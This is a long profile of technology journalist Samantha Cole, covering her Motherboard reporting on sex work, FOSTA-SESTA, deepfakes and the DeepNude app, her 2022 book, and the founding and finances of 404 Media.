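# Samantha Cole: from Motherboard reporter to 404 Media co-founder

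## How did Samantha Cole come to write about sex and the internet?

Samantha Cole, who also writes as Sam Cole, is an American technology journalist and a co-founder of 404 Media, a technology news site that she and three colleagues started in August 2023. Her 404 Media author page, *Samantha Cole*, lists her subjects as sexuality, the adult industry, online culture and AI. She is best known for a December 2017 article that brought deepfakes to wide attention, which she wrote while working at Motherboard, Vice's science and technology section. Cole covered the adult industry as technology news when, by her account, few reporters did. One of the problems she found there, fabricated sexual images of real people, has since reached schools and state legislatures.

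A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Non-consensual intimate imagery is a wider category that covers sexual images of a real person, genuine or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fabricated nude. 404 Media is journalist-owned, meaning that its reporters own it and it has no outside investors.

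### From local papers to Motherboard

Cole went into journalism straight from college. In Mother Jones' *The Sex Life of the Internet*, an interview about her 2022 book, she recalled starting with features and profiles, then moving to New York and writing about science and space. Hachette Speakers Bureau's *Samantha Cole*, a publisher's biography, lists "hyper-local newspapers", Popular Science, the business magazine Fast Company and the broadcaster Al Jazeera among her employers. It gives no dates, so the order in which she worked for the last three is uncertain.

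Cole turned to covering the internet around 2016, out of an older interest in how people live. She told Mother Jones in 2022 that she had spent the past six years on platforms, moderation (how companies decide what users may post) and what people do online, because so much of life now happens there. She found sex work and gender the most interesting part of that beat and kept covering them.

Motherboard suited that interest. Vice began in 1994 as a newsprint monthly in Montreal and launched the site in 2009, according to its job advertisement *Associate Editor, Motherboard*, which promised a publication that "skips the useless tech hype". Motherboard asked outside contributors for stories about cryonics, the science of training pigeons, NSA spy gadgets and the internship program at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, all of which a reporter could write without a technology company's goodwill.

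Much of the technology press did need that goodwill. Jason Koebler, Motherboard's former editor-in-chief and another founder of 404 Media, explained why in *Reporting Critically on Tech*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us that he and Cole recorded three days after the new site's launch. A company with a new feature offers one publication an exclusive, with interviews, on condition that the article appears at a set time. Publications that annoy the company stop getting exclusives. Pressure can also come from inside the newsroom, when a junior reporter's critical story damages a senior colleague's relations with a press office. Koebler said Motherboard's staff ignored product launches and got their exclusives from workers, such as delivery drivers who passed on a document about a new surveillance program at Amazon. If they wrote about an iPhone, they focused on encryption and what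 it meant for privacy.

Koebler and Cole were praising their own former workplace, and Koebler admitted he was bragging. He granted that the publications he had in mind did good critical work alongside the access pieces. Cole thought Motherboard had helped push the rest of the technology press toward scepticism, though she called this claim possibly egotistical. It is hard to test because coverage of the big platforms became more critical almost everywhere in those years.

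Cole wanted to work at Motherboard long before she did. Its newsletter used to include small doodles, so she drew one and sent it to the editors as a plea for a job. She then freelanced until, she jokes, they were legally required to give her a phone, a desk and finally a paycheck.

No source gives the date of that first paycheck. On the podcast, Cole loosely linked her hiring to a union contract from 2016 or 2017, but warned that she might have the year wrong. In February 2018 the radio host Ira Flatow introduced her as Motherboard's assistant editor in Science Friday's *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future* (2018). An undated Motherboard masthead lists her as staff writer and also includes Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox, with whom she later founded 404 Media. The Hachette biography, which mentions a 2020 award nomination and so dates from that year or later, calls her a senior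 staff writer. By November 2022 she was a senior editor, according to Mother Jones and a later biography, Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Samantha Cole*. She seems to have moved from staff writer to senior staff writer to senior editor. "Assistant editor" doesn't fit that sequence well, and may be an early title or the radio host's mistake.

### Staying in the community

Koebler said the four founders all report by embedding, which means finding a community, online or offline, and staying in it, while another reporter would visit once, write about it and leave. On the podcast, Cole gave the example of a story from 404 Media's first week about people who used AI to make horror pornography. She joined the Discord server (a group chat) where they gathered and asked the makers what drew them to it and whether the implications ever worried them. She also interviewed sociologists, scholars of pornography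 and a pornographer with thirty years in the business.

Sources in communities that the press had treated badly were asking Cole for proof that she did not mean them harm, so while at Motherboard she put up a public page for them with samples of her past work. The page explains that "off the record" applies only if both sides agree to it first, and that anonymity is very likely on a sensitive subject. She promises never to ask for a legal name, an age or an exact location unless it matters to the story, and tells sources they can always refuse to talk. These terms help protect people such as sex workers, whose legal names could lead a stalker to their homes. But readers cannot check an anonymous source and have to trust that Cole did.

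Cole uses Pornhub, the free pornography site, as her example when she explains her beat. She said on the podcast that much of the earlier coverage consisted of charts from the company's publicist about what people searched for during the Super Bowl. By her account, she and her colleagues were among the first in the mainstream press to treat the site as a technology company as important as Facebook or Google, and to interview the people whose living depended on it.

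Treating Pornhub as a platform leads a reporter to ask where the videos come from, who gets paid, and how the design affects users. Cole answered these questions in an interview for the radio station KCRW, which Ta wrote up in *Porn, Playboy JPEGs, AI*. She said free "tube" sites grew on videos that users had taken from paid membership sites, which cost producers income and taught viewers that nobody pays for pornography. The owners also design the sites to keep visitors from leaving, she added, a complaint critics also make about social media. Cole has continued to cover the subject at 404 Media, including the $5 million settlement in which Pornhub's parent company, Aylo, resolved claims by the Federal Trade Commission and the state of Utah that it had deceived users about child sexual abuse material on the site.

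In an interview with Kaul Padte, in *A History of How the Internet Shaped Our Sex Lives*, Cole recalled her long article on authenticity in cam modelling, or performing live by webcam. She found that the first people to broadcast their lives from their bedrooms in the 1990s had proved that an audience wanted something unscripted, and that today's performers continue to offer it. Viewers come for the sex, and many also come to talk to the model or to one another.

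### The 2022 book

Cole gathered this material into *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex*, which Workman published in November 2022. The first claim in the title is that sexual demand led to much of the internet's everyday technology and business practices. In a five-point summary for the Next Big Idea Club, published under the same title, Cole lists browser cookies, affiliate marketing, webcams, site subscriptions and online card payments among the things that dating entrepreneurs and pornographers invented or made popular. The second claim is that the internet shifted power in the sex trade toward performers. Under the old studio system, a performer usually needed an agent or a producer, and the studio owned the footage. With a webcam and a clip site, performers could keep their own material and work from home.

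A third theme is who lost that power again. Kirkus Reviews quotes Cole calling *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex* "a history of control". According to Publishers Weekly, the later chapters describe how free sites that depend on users' data shifted power back toward large companies, while Facebook's and Instagram's rules marginalised queer and other nonconforming sexual material.

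Her best-known example is the Playboy test image. In the early 1970s, researchers in a computer laboratory, most of them men, were developing ways to process pictures digitally and needed a standard test image. They were bored with using baskets of fruit and flowers and wanted a human subject. Somebody had a copy of Playboy, so they scanned the centrefold, a photograph of a model named Lena Sjööblom, from the shoulders up. Engineers went on testing with the image for decades, including while developing the JPEG format. Sjööblom learned of this only when an imaging society invited her to its 1997 conference.

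The story is weaker evidence that sex built the internet than it first seems. By Cole's own account, the researchers were already doing the work and already had pictures to use. The magazine gave them a livelier one, and they cropped out the nudity. The story is much better evidence about consent, because a woman's picture became a piece of technical infrastructure and for years nobody using it seems to have thought she should know.

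The second case comes from the multi-user domains, or MUDs, where people met by typing descriptions of what their characters said and did. In one, a player whose character was an evil clown took control of other people's characters and wrote them into scenes of graphic sexual violence. The details match a well-known episode of the early 1990s in LambdaMOO, a virtual mansion that, as Undark puts it, "is really just a string of code". The attack involved no physical contact, but it threw the community into chaos because the players treated the place as part of their real social lives.

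When Mother Jones asked whether it was assault, Cole declined to draw a line. She thought one had to begin with what the people involved had experienced, and pointed out that the question has come back with virtual reality, where a victim can take the headset off and may still have been harassed. She applies the same reasoning to deepfakes. She told Kaul Padte that the ethics get easier once people accept that bodily autonomy can extend beyond the physical body, and that most discussions leave out a second victim, the performer whose body and work the video's maker has taken.

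Reviewers mostly liked Cole's book, *How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex*, though several had reservations. Kirkus Reviews found it engaging, and Library Journal called it informative and readable. Broken Pencil valued it as something close to archaeology, since so little of the early amateur internet survives in any archive, but its reviewer thought the references to recent events had already dated. Publishers Weekly called the book immersive and thought-provoking but said that Cole tended to overstate the claim that the internet is built on sex. Eden (2024), in *Book Review*, enjoyed how the book wanders but found it "wide but sometimes shallow".

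The harshest review was *'How Sex Changed the Internet and the Internet Changed Sex'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason. The reviewer, who covers the same beat, had expected to love the book but found plenty of good anecdotes and too little data or analysis to connect them. She also objected to what she saw as a reflexive hostility to technology companies, citing a passage that blames Apple for the death of an early message board because the company had given computers to schools, whose pupils then flooded the board with abuse. Cole's own words give some support to the complaint about overreach. In the book she states as fact that demand for sex built the shopping cart, but in her summary for the Next Big Idea Club she says only that the founder of an early dating site "claims to have invented" it.

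### FOSTA-SESTA and the question of activism

The book's argument about control leads to FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 US law that made websites liable for some user content connected with prostitution or sex trafficking. The name combines two bills, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act and the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act. Since 1996, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had protected websites from liability for what their users did. Supporters of the new law argued that this protection had let advertising sites, especially Backpage, make money from trafficking while victims' lawsuits failed. They said a company that knowingly profits from such advertisements should have to answer for it in court.

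Cole does not dispute the law's aim of preventing trafficking. She told Mother Jones that nobody in the sex industry wants more trafficking and that many who work in it are survivors. She objects first that lawmakers passed the bills without taking into account the views of sex workers, who had lobbied against them on Capitol Hill. She also argues that taking away the websites sends workers back to settings where they have less control. The internet had let them post their own advertisements and vet clients before meeting them. Kristen DiAngelo, whom Cole interviewed for the book, remembered an earlier time when anyone who worked in person expected physical danger. When platforms also ban talk of sex work, workers have a harder time warning one another. To prevent trafficking, Cole would start with housing and income, which she concedes are much harder to fix.

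The point about vetting is the strongest part of this argument because it concerns harm to some of the people the law was meant to protect. Cole's claim in the Next Big Idea Club summary that the law "conflated all sexual speech as trafficking" goes too far, since the statute deals with prostitution and trafficking. Companies that later removed sex education or nudity were applying their own rules, perhaps out of fear of the law, and Cole herself traces the urge to censor such things to the Puritans. She gives no figures in these interviews for violence or trafficking before and after 2018, so even if the law hurt sex workers, the interviews don't show whether it helped anyone else.

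The Mother Jones interviewer suggested to Cole that she sounded rather like an activist. Cole replied that she did not consider herself one full time, but that she counted a good deal of activism as journalism and did not believe unbiased journalism exists. In her view, every reporter chooses a frame and has a duty to choose the one truest to the situation. She thought the choice was clear with FOSTA-SESTA, because people were being hurt and legislators were saying the opposite. That standard is defensible for a reporter who has spent years listening to one side of a dispute, though it leaves her to judge when she has heard enough from the other. She goes further in the summary of her book, telling readers that "we have to stand against discrimination of sex workers", which is advocacy by most definitions.

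## What did Cole report about deepfakes at Motherboard, and what followed?

Cole's best-known article, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, appeared on 11 December 2017 (Cole, 2017). It described a pornographic video in which a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" had replaced the performer's face with that of the actress Gal Gadot. His username, a play on "deep learning" and "fake", became the word for the technique. He had posted similar videos of four other famous women. Cole wrote that the Gadot video would not fool anyone who looked closely, since a box sometimes appeared around the face and the mouth did not match the words. She found it striking that he had apparently made it alone, with free software.

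Motherboard seems to have learned of the video from a Twitter message. In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, one of Cole's colleagues recalls receiving it from someone who had seen the clip on Reddit. Cole and her editors traced the video's maker to a forum where users had for years pasted celebrities' faces onto still photographs of pornographic performers. She wrote in a 2018 essay for Vice that he was working in the open. But he would not give his name, and he talked to her only through Reddit's private messages. He soon stopped replying, and Cole thought his creation had grown too big for his comfort.

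He told Cole he was a programmer with an interest in machine learning who had "found a clever way to do face-swap". In general terms, he trained a neural network to reconstruct one woman's face from distorted pictures of it. The network then treated any other face as another distorted picture of hers and turned it into her face. When Cole asked whether he had thought about consent, revenge porn and blackmail, he didn't address consent, but said that people can misuse any technology and nobody can prevent it. He compared his work to the film that recreated the actor Paul Walker after Walker's death, and thought it wasn't a bad thing for more ordinary people to take up machine learning.

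The AI researcher Alex Champandard told Cole that such videos were "no longer rocket science" and that an ordinary computer could produce one in hours or days. He wanted a loud public debate, and hoped that detection tools and better rules would follow. Cole also asked adult performers about the videos. Grace Evangeline said that performers were used to finding their work on free sites without permission, but that she had never seen anything like this. She said that a fake sex scene takes away the celebrity's consent. Alia Janine, a retired performer, saw contempt for both the actress and the performers whose scene the maker had taken. Cole predicted that an amateur could soon make a fake sex tape of someone they wanted to harass, using the photographs that people post of themselves.

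### FakeApp and the platform bans

The prediction came true in less than two months. On 24 January 2018, Cole reported on FakeApp, a program from another Reddit user that let people who could not code make the videos too. Its developer told Motherboard that he eventually wanted to reduce the process to a single button, according to Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018). Motherboard also found people using the program on friends, classmates and former partners, according to Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of ‘Deepfake’ celebrity porn videos*, which said the program had reportedly been downloaded more than 100,000 times.

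Gfycat, a host for short looping clips, was among the first companies to respond. Cafolla (2018), in *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting*, quoted the company as saying it found the videos objectionable and was removing them. Gfycat's terms did not mention fake pornography, so it relied on a general ban on objectionable material. Reddit users complained of a "targeted purge", insisted they meant no harm and began looking for other hosts. Pornhub told Motherboard about its own ban on 6 February, according to The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018).

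Questions from Motherboard prompted at least some of these decisions. Motherboard's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn* reports that Twitter suspended an account that posted deepfakes within hours of the reporter asking about it. Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub had also announced their positions within hours of first hearing about the practice. Reddit, where the practice began, had ignored Motherboard's requests for comment for 12 days.

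On 7 February 2018 Reddit rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography and shut down r/deepfakes, the forum that fans of the videos had set up. Motherboard's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported that the forum had nearly 90,000 members. Reddit also closed older forums for photoshopped celebrity pornography, which it had tolerated for years. It left up a forum about FakeApp that carried no pornography.

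The bans worked in part. In April, BuzzFeed found more than 70 deepfakes through a simple search on Pornhub, as The Next Web reported in *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018). A dedicated site called MrDeepFakes had opened eight days after Reddit's ban. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) collected posts from the site's discussion forum and from what survives of r/deepfakes. The newer forum averaged about 725 posts a month from 2020 to August 2021, less than a tenth of the traffic on r/deepfakes in January 2018. This suggests the bans greatly reduced discussion in the community. The post counts are weak evidence about the number of videos or viewers, though, because MrDeepFakes existed mainly to host videos.

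### The 2018 essay

Cole gave her own reading of these months in the essay for Vice, which came out in June 2018. She complained that news coverage had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" and on to fake news and invented nuclear launches. She wanted readers to keep in mind that deepfakes began as a way for men to do as they liked with women's bodies.

Cole based her reporting on weeks of reading the forums, where users swapped tips and discussed real women in terms of datasets and training times. She also spoke to a YouTuber with a modest following, who held back tears as she explained that she had learned of the videos when her middle-school-aged viewers found them and asked if it was really her. Cole described the deepfake forums as part of a longer history of male-dominated online spaces, where men had traded explicit pictures of women for years with little objection.

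The essay is convincing about how these men talked but less secure about their motives, which Cole infers from their posts. The origin of a tool also does not determine how it is later used. MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020) describes a documentary about the persecution of gay people in Chechnya that used the technique to disguise 23 people in danger. But according to the same article, the vast majority of deepfakes were still pornography. Timmerman and colleagues later found that 98.5% of the demand in the MrDeepFakes market for commissioned work was for pornography made without the consent of the person shown.

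### Was Cole first?

404 Media says on its founders page that Cole was "the first journalist to uncover deepfakes". Vice, her employer at the time, said she broke the story. Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019) credits her more narrowly, for reporting that brought deepfakes to mainstream attention. MIT Technology Review also credits Cole with the discovery, but dates it to 2018.

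The 2018 date is wrong, because other outlets picked up the story on 12 December 2017, the day after Cole's article. Their reports included The Next Web's *AI creates fake celebrity porn for Redditors to fap to* (2017) and Firstpost's *Programmer uses machine learning to make a fake porn video* (2017), which named Motherboard as its source. The later date may reflect when the public noticed. *Conjecturing fearful futures* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, 2021) used Google search data to date the first circulation of the word "deepfake" to January 2018.

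Accounts of when r/deepfakes opened also conflict. Timothy Anderson, of Stanford University's electrical engineering department, gives 2 November 2017, while Motherboard says that fans created the subreddit in the weeks after the site's discovery in December. The posts that Timmerman and colleagues recovered start on 14 December, but their archive is incomplete, so the opening date remains uncertain.

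On either account, Reddit users were watching the videos before any journalist wrote about them. The maker posted in public and a stranger alerted one of Cole's colleagues, so "uncover" is a generous word. In her essay, Cole claims only that she and her editors published the first in-depth article on the phenomenon, which the dated coverage supports.

### DeepNude

Eighteen months after the first article, making a fake took far less effort. In *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click*, published on 26 June, Cole (2019) reported on DeepNude, a nudify app that had launched three days earlier. Emanuel Maiberg contributed reporting. DeepNude produced a fake nude in about 30 seconds with no technical skill required, whereas a believable face-swapped video still took hours or days. The free version put a large watermark over the picture, while the $50 version used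 a small "FAKE" stamp that was easy to remove.

Motherboard tested the app on dozens of photographs, and the results ranged from passably realistic to badly distorted. The app worked only on women, and it added a vulva to a picture of a man. The developer, who went by "Alberto", said this was because nude pictures of women were easier to find online. He said he got the idea from advertisements for X-ray glasses in old magazines, and that he needed money after other businesses had failed. Without prompting, he told Cole he had asked himself whether the app could hurt someone. He had decided that anyone could do the same with Photoshop, and that somebody else would build it within a year if he did not.

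Katelyn Bowden, who ran an organisation against revenge porn, pointed out that a woman could now become a victim without having taken a nude photograph. The attorney Carrie Goldberg added that most state revenge porn laws would not help such a victim, because the body in the picture was not her own.

Alberto withdrew the app the next day, 27 June, after visitors crashed its server, saying the world was "not yet ready for DeepNude". Cole (2019), in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, noted that he called himself just a technology enthusiast, much as the first deepfakes maker had. Alberto conceded that copies would circulate, and Poynter (2019) reported that the code had already spread online. GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Discord then banned the copies. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against non-consensual intimate imagery, said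 it wished there were a way to disable every version, according to AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019).

Some readers blamed Motherboard for publicizing the app. The software engineer Kelly Ellis suggested that Cole had taken an obscure, harmful app and made it go viral, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Some evidence supports this complaint. BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* traced the attention to Motherboard's article, and Alberto said he had expected only a few sales a month. Press coverage may also have helped r/deepfakes grow in early 2018, when it went from about 15,000 members to nearly 90,000 in roughly two weeks of heavy coverage, although FakeApp was spreading in the same weeks and would have drawn people anyway.

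Cole, however, had expected platforms to act once they knew about DeepNude, and they did. Nobody knows how far the app would have spread without her article. Columbia Journalism Review recommended that reporters link sparingly and sometimes delay a story. It gave an example from Motherboard, where Joseph Cox checked that the copies on GitHub were gone before he published a follow-up about their removal.

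The complaint about the pictures was harder to answer. The article had opened with a censored DeepNude image of a pop star and included four others, each image beside the original photograph. The Wire Science's *Fake Nudes Could Become a Big Problem*, a reprint from Slate, argued that the text had already explained what the app did and that the pictures victimised the women in them. It proposed setting the same very high bar for publishing such images as for photographs of dead bodies. The day after publication, Vice removed all five, apologised, and put up a screenshot of a torso with no identifying features. In the editor's note, Vice maintained that showing the consequences of new technology was important, but accepted that the images could harm the people in them.

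The critics were right about the pictures, because Cole condemned the making of nudes without consent in her article, yet Motherboard had made several and shown them to a large audience. Cole did not respond to Slate's request for comment. In an email to Columbia Journalism Review, she wrote that reporters decide every day what is newsworthy, what may be a bid for attention and what is too small to cover, and called this "our core job as journalists". That is a reasonable defence of running the story, but it does not explain why Motherboard needed to include the pictures.

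### Which harms came

Critics later objected that the press had warned about the wrong thing. The historian Daniel Immerwahr asked why deepfakes had done so little of the political damage experts predicted, first in a November 2023 magazine essay and then in The New Yorker's podcast episode *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)*. A month later, RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) observed that the danger to democracy always seemed imminent. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) accused the press of panic and called people's appetite for gossip the bigger problem.

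Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson, at Cardiff University and the University of Minnesota, had already examined the early predictions. They searched a news database for English-language stories from 1 January 2018 to 1 July 2019 that used the term at least three times and ran to 500 words or more. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 387 stories, 58% of them from American outlets. Both researchers read these closely and sorted them by theme. Most of the stories described worst cases. Because hardly any harmful political deepfakes existed, journalists described detailed hypothetical ones, such as a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call this habit "conjectured specificity". Several newsrooms also produced their own deepfakes to show what the technology could do, including ones of Barack Obama and the actress Emma Thompson.

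The two scholars say coverage started with the Reddit forum, quickly turned to politics, and returned to pornography only with DeepNude. This fits Cole's complaint in the Vice essay but doesn't prove it, because they chose to study the consequences for politics and journalism, and they note that many stories throughout the period mentioned pornography. They don't say how many.

Cole judged the danger of deepfakes better than most of the press. The harassment of private individuals that she predicted in December 2017 had begun by the end of January. But she also contributed to the wider alarm. Her first article warned of a world where anyone could fabricate believable videos of people saying and doing things they never did. In an interview with NPR (2018) she named politicians as easy targets, and she appeared on a Science Friday programme about a coming "information apocalypse". Her essay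 criticising the shift in focus to fake news appeared a few months later.

Immerwahr also qualified his claim with "so far", and video generators have improved enormously since 2023. His objection is about elections and public trust in video, so it doesn't apply to the abuse of women that Cole had reported from the start.

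## Why did Cole and three colleagues leave Vice to found 404 Media, and has it worked?

Cole and three Motherboard colleagues resigned from Vice in the summer of 2023, after the company had filed for bankruptcy, and launched 404 Media on 22 August. They wanted a say in how their employer spent the money their reporting earned, and they were tired of waiting for the next layoff. All four have since made a full-time living from the new company. They keep most of its figures private, so the evidence that it is doing well comes largely from them.

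### Debt and layoffs at Vice

Vice had taken in far more money than it could repay. In 2017 the private equity firm TPG invested $450 million at a $5.7 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2023). Disney invested $400 million and wrote it off in 2019, according to NPR's *Vice Media, once worth $5.7 billion, files for bankruptcy* (2023). Vice then looked for a buyer at more than $1 billion and found none. On 15 May 2023 it filed for Chapter 11 protection, which let it keep operating while a court supervised its sale. It owed $834 million, and a group of its lenders offered $225 million for it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vice Media files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* (2023).

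Koebler, who had read the filing as an employee, said on Tech Won't Save Us that Vice kept borrowing at high interest to satisfy earlier investors, until it had to accept terms that let lenders seize the company if it failed to pay. He thought Vice had brought in about $700 million in 2022 and still lost money, largely because of interest and its many offices. He didn't much blame the executives, and pointed to a million decisions over twenty years. Jason Mollica, a communication professor at American University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that publishers like Vice had also lost readers and advertising because Facebook and other networks changed their algorithms.

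Motherboard's team was shrinking, and Koebler said he had not been able to hire anyone for more than three years. When Vice turned a Motherboard story into a documentary, the team received none of the proceeds. Maiberg told Aftermath, in *The Ups And Downs Of Growing An Independent News Site*, that Motherboard beat every goal it was given, but managers still ordered layoffs because of problems in unrelated parts of the company. In a 2025 update on 404 Media, however, the founders recalled executives telling them early in the pandemic that their department was millions of dollars short of its advertising goals despite record traffic. Pay cuts and mass layoffs followed, even though the writers did not sell the advertising.

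### The bonuses and the severance fund

Vice laid off more than 100 people on 27 April 2023. The next day its executives received retention bonuses totalling more than $1 million, The Daily Beast reported from court documents. TheWrap (2023) put total executive pay in the year before the filing at $11 million. Cox, then still at Vice, posted some of the figures on Twitter and complained that he couldn't get a ten-cent court record because the company wasn't paying its bills, according to Mediaite's *Vice Media Reporter Posts Eye-Popping Compensation to Company Executives*.

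These sums were tiny beside Vice's $834 million debt and did not bankrupt the company, but they angered the staff because people who had lost their jobs were not getting their severance. According to VICE Union's *Help Laid-Off VICE Workers Screwed By Bankruptcy* (2023), bankruptcy law capped severance at $15,150, including healthcare, for anyone whose last working day was before the filing, even though some had contracts that promised more. Those who left later had to wait for court approval. On 17 August, five days before 404 Media launched, dozens of them had still received nothing.

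Cole belonged to the union throughout her time at Vice and served on its leadership committee for about a year. She said on Tech Won't Save Us that the raise she got from a union contract had changed her life, and that small wins had kept her going. One campaign was for a bike rack on the roof, after a theft. She said that towards the end the union no longer knew who was in charge at Vice, and compared it to dealing with the Wizard of Oz.

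She also said she had helped start the GoFundMe appeal for colleagues whose severance was late. The appeal lists Sara David, a former Vice editor and an officer of the Writers Guild of America, East, as its organiser, and Mediaite's *‘A Ghost of Itself’* credits David with starting it. The appeal reached its first goal of $10,000 in four hours. It had raised $32,531 by 11 July, according to Hell Gate's *VICE Ran Out of Money (For Everyone Except Its Executives)* (2023), and the union reopened it in August.

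### Four resignations

All four founders of 404 Media resigned from Vice. Cole (2026) recalls in *We Are Going to Be Okay* that "we each put in our notice". Some accounts imply that they were laid off; NewsJunkie, for example, writes that they started 404 Media after "Motherboard's staff lost their jobs". Cole's last day was 21 August 2023, the day before the launch, and she described her alarm when Vice shut off her email and she realised she had quit. Motherboard was still publishing, and both she and Koebler wished its remaining staff well.

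Koebler, the editor-in-chief, and Maiberg had been Motherboard's top two editors, and Cox had been a senior writer, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Vice Staffers Launch New Tech Outlet Weeks After Bankruptcy Sale*. Cole had thought about joining another publication, taking an ordinary copywriting job or leaving the field. She told Columbia Journalism Review, in *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism* (2024), that the executives' bonuses helped her decide, since the staff had been "scraping by" to pay for freelancers and basic services.

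The jobs they gave up would probably not have lasted. In February 2024 Vice, which its new owners had bought for $350 million, announced that it would stop publishing on Vice.com and lay off several hundred people, according to the Associated Press article *Vice Media, once valued at $5.7 billion, is shutting down Vice.com* (2024).

### Starting with $4,000

Each founder put in about $1,000, and they did not spend all of it before the launch. Aaron Shapiro, a former Vice designer, built the site on Ghost, an open-source publishing system that cost $80 a month. The founders took no outside investment and rented no office. They chose the address 404media.co because, Koebler said, the ".com" version cost around $100,000. For the first months they lived partly on savings.

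In their launch post on 404 Media, the founders argued that companies like Vice had enough readers and revenue but failed because of reckless growth, inflated valuations and overheads. They proposed instead to "pay journalists to do journalism". Koebler had worked out that if a few thousand of Motherboard's millions of monthly readers paid to subscribe, the founders could cover their rent, and any more subscribers would let them hire. He estimated that the company needed less than $1 million a year.

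The legal owner of 404 Media is Dark Mode, LLC, a California company in which each founder holds 25%. "Journalist-owned" is a safer description than "cooperative", a term some writers use that is only loosely accurate. The four founders share control and, according to a passage from a Nieman Lab report reposted on mousehub, take equal pay. But a worker cooperative normally lets its workers become voting members, and there is no sign that the contributors who joined later have a share. Cole was cautious from the start. In an interview excerpted by Talking Biz News, she called the company "journalist-owned" and said they were being careful not to label it worker-owned yet because they didn't know what would happen once they hired people.

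### Copies and the email wall

For its first five months, 404 Media kept almost everything free because the founders wanted their stories to have as much effect as possible. Around December 2023, they noticed that sites with names like World Nation News were publishing AI-reworded versions of their articles, some of which appeared in Google News. Cox wrote about the practice, and one of the sites copied that article too. Cole told On the Media's *Not an Internet Error* that it felt awful and sometimes a little hopeless, because a new publication already ranked poorly in search results and the copies appeared as soon as a story came out.

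In January 2024 the founders began requiring an email address to read most articles. Koebler (2024), in *We Need Your Email Address*, explained that search engines and social networks had become unreliable ways to reach readers, whereas a mailing list belonged to the company. He hoped that some of the people on it would eventually pay. The requirement also kept out some bots, although Cole admitted it didn't stop them all. Readers who won't give an address can't see those articles. The founders had promised at the launch to keep articles based mainly on public records outside the paywall.

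### Does the arithmetic work?

Tameez (2024) reported the company's first success on 12 February in *Six months in, journalist-owned tech publication 404 Media is profitable*. MediaPost's *404 Media Says It Is Profitable Six Months In* noted that the founders had taken back their $1,000 each but gave no figures. "Profitable" means less here than at a company with a fixed payroll, because the owners meet every month to review income and pay themselves from what is left. In April 2024, Koebler told Columbia Journalism Review that he had stopped draining his savings and was "getting to a point" where the site could pay his rent.

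Cole told On the Media in September 2024 that the site had around 6,000 paid subscribers, which is the best public figure. A subscription cost $10 a month or $100 a year, so 6,000 subscribers would bring in $600,000 to $720,000 a year, depending on how many paid monthly. Split four ways, that is $150,000 to $180,000 for each founder before expenses.

This is only an estimate. Advertising, merchandise and a "superfan" tier that Cole priced at $100 a month would add to it, while payment fees, insurance, lawyers, contributors and discounts would reduce what the founders could take home. *Support CYBER JOURNALISM With Our Cyber Monday Sale* (Cox, 2026), for example, offered 25% off annual subscriptions on 30 November. If all 6,000 subscribers had paid that price, they would have brought in $450,000. Still, the estimate fits Koebler's original target and makes the founders' claim to a full-time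 living believable.

No newer public count has appeared. In April 2025 the founders said only that "thousands" of subscribers provided the vast majority of revenue. They have also discussed the numbers in an anniversary episode for paying subscribers. Defector, a staff-owned sports and culture site that helped inspire 404 Media, publishes its revenue and its operating expenses of about $4.5 million in an annual report, so outsiders can judge its finances more easily than 404 Media's.

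Margot Susca, a journalism professor at American University, warned in Columbia Journalism Review that excellent journalists may know nothing about running a company. She would still bet on one of the worker-owned sites outlasting one owned by private equity.

### Growing slowly

The founders have added people cautiously. Jules Roscoe, another former Motherboard writer, joined in 2024 as a paid fellow. Becky Ferreira then started a Saturday science newsletter, The Abstract, Case Harts took on social media part-time, and Matthew Gault began writing regularly about the military and AI. In November 2024 the company agreed to let Wired republish some of its stories, and by August 2025 the two publications were also reporting a few investigations together. Wired's editor-in-chief, Katie Drummond, is the founders' former boss.

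Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton subpoenaed 404 Media for its sources on an article. A larger publisher would have lawyers on staff for such a case. The founders fought off the demand with their lawyer's help, and wrote in their second anniversary post that this had been expensive and that subscribers' money had made it possible.

In their first anniversary post on 404 Media (2024), the founders called getting discovered by readers their biggest challenge. They later wrote that personal recommendations worked best, though they couldn't tell exactly where new subscribers came from. They set up a referral scheme that rewarded readers with merchandise. In April 2025 they reported that growth had slowed as people who had lost their jobs, or feared they would, cancelled their subscriptions. Defector had a similar year, with steady revenue but fewer new subscribers than it had hoped for.

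Cole has spoken frankly about the company's other weak points. Her pay varied from month to month, and in September 2024 the company still offered no health insurance. She was using COBRA, which lets people in the United States keep a former employer's plan at their own expense, and said the founders wanted to arrange cover before they hired anyone. Whether they have done so since is not public. Asked whether readers would tire of paying $10 a month to each of several small publications, she agreed that "subscription fatigue is real". She planned to keep producing work worth the money and to seek income from several sources, which is sensible, though readers can still afford only a limited number of subscriptions.

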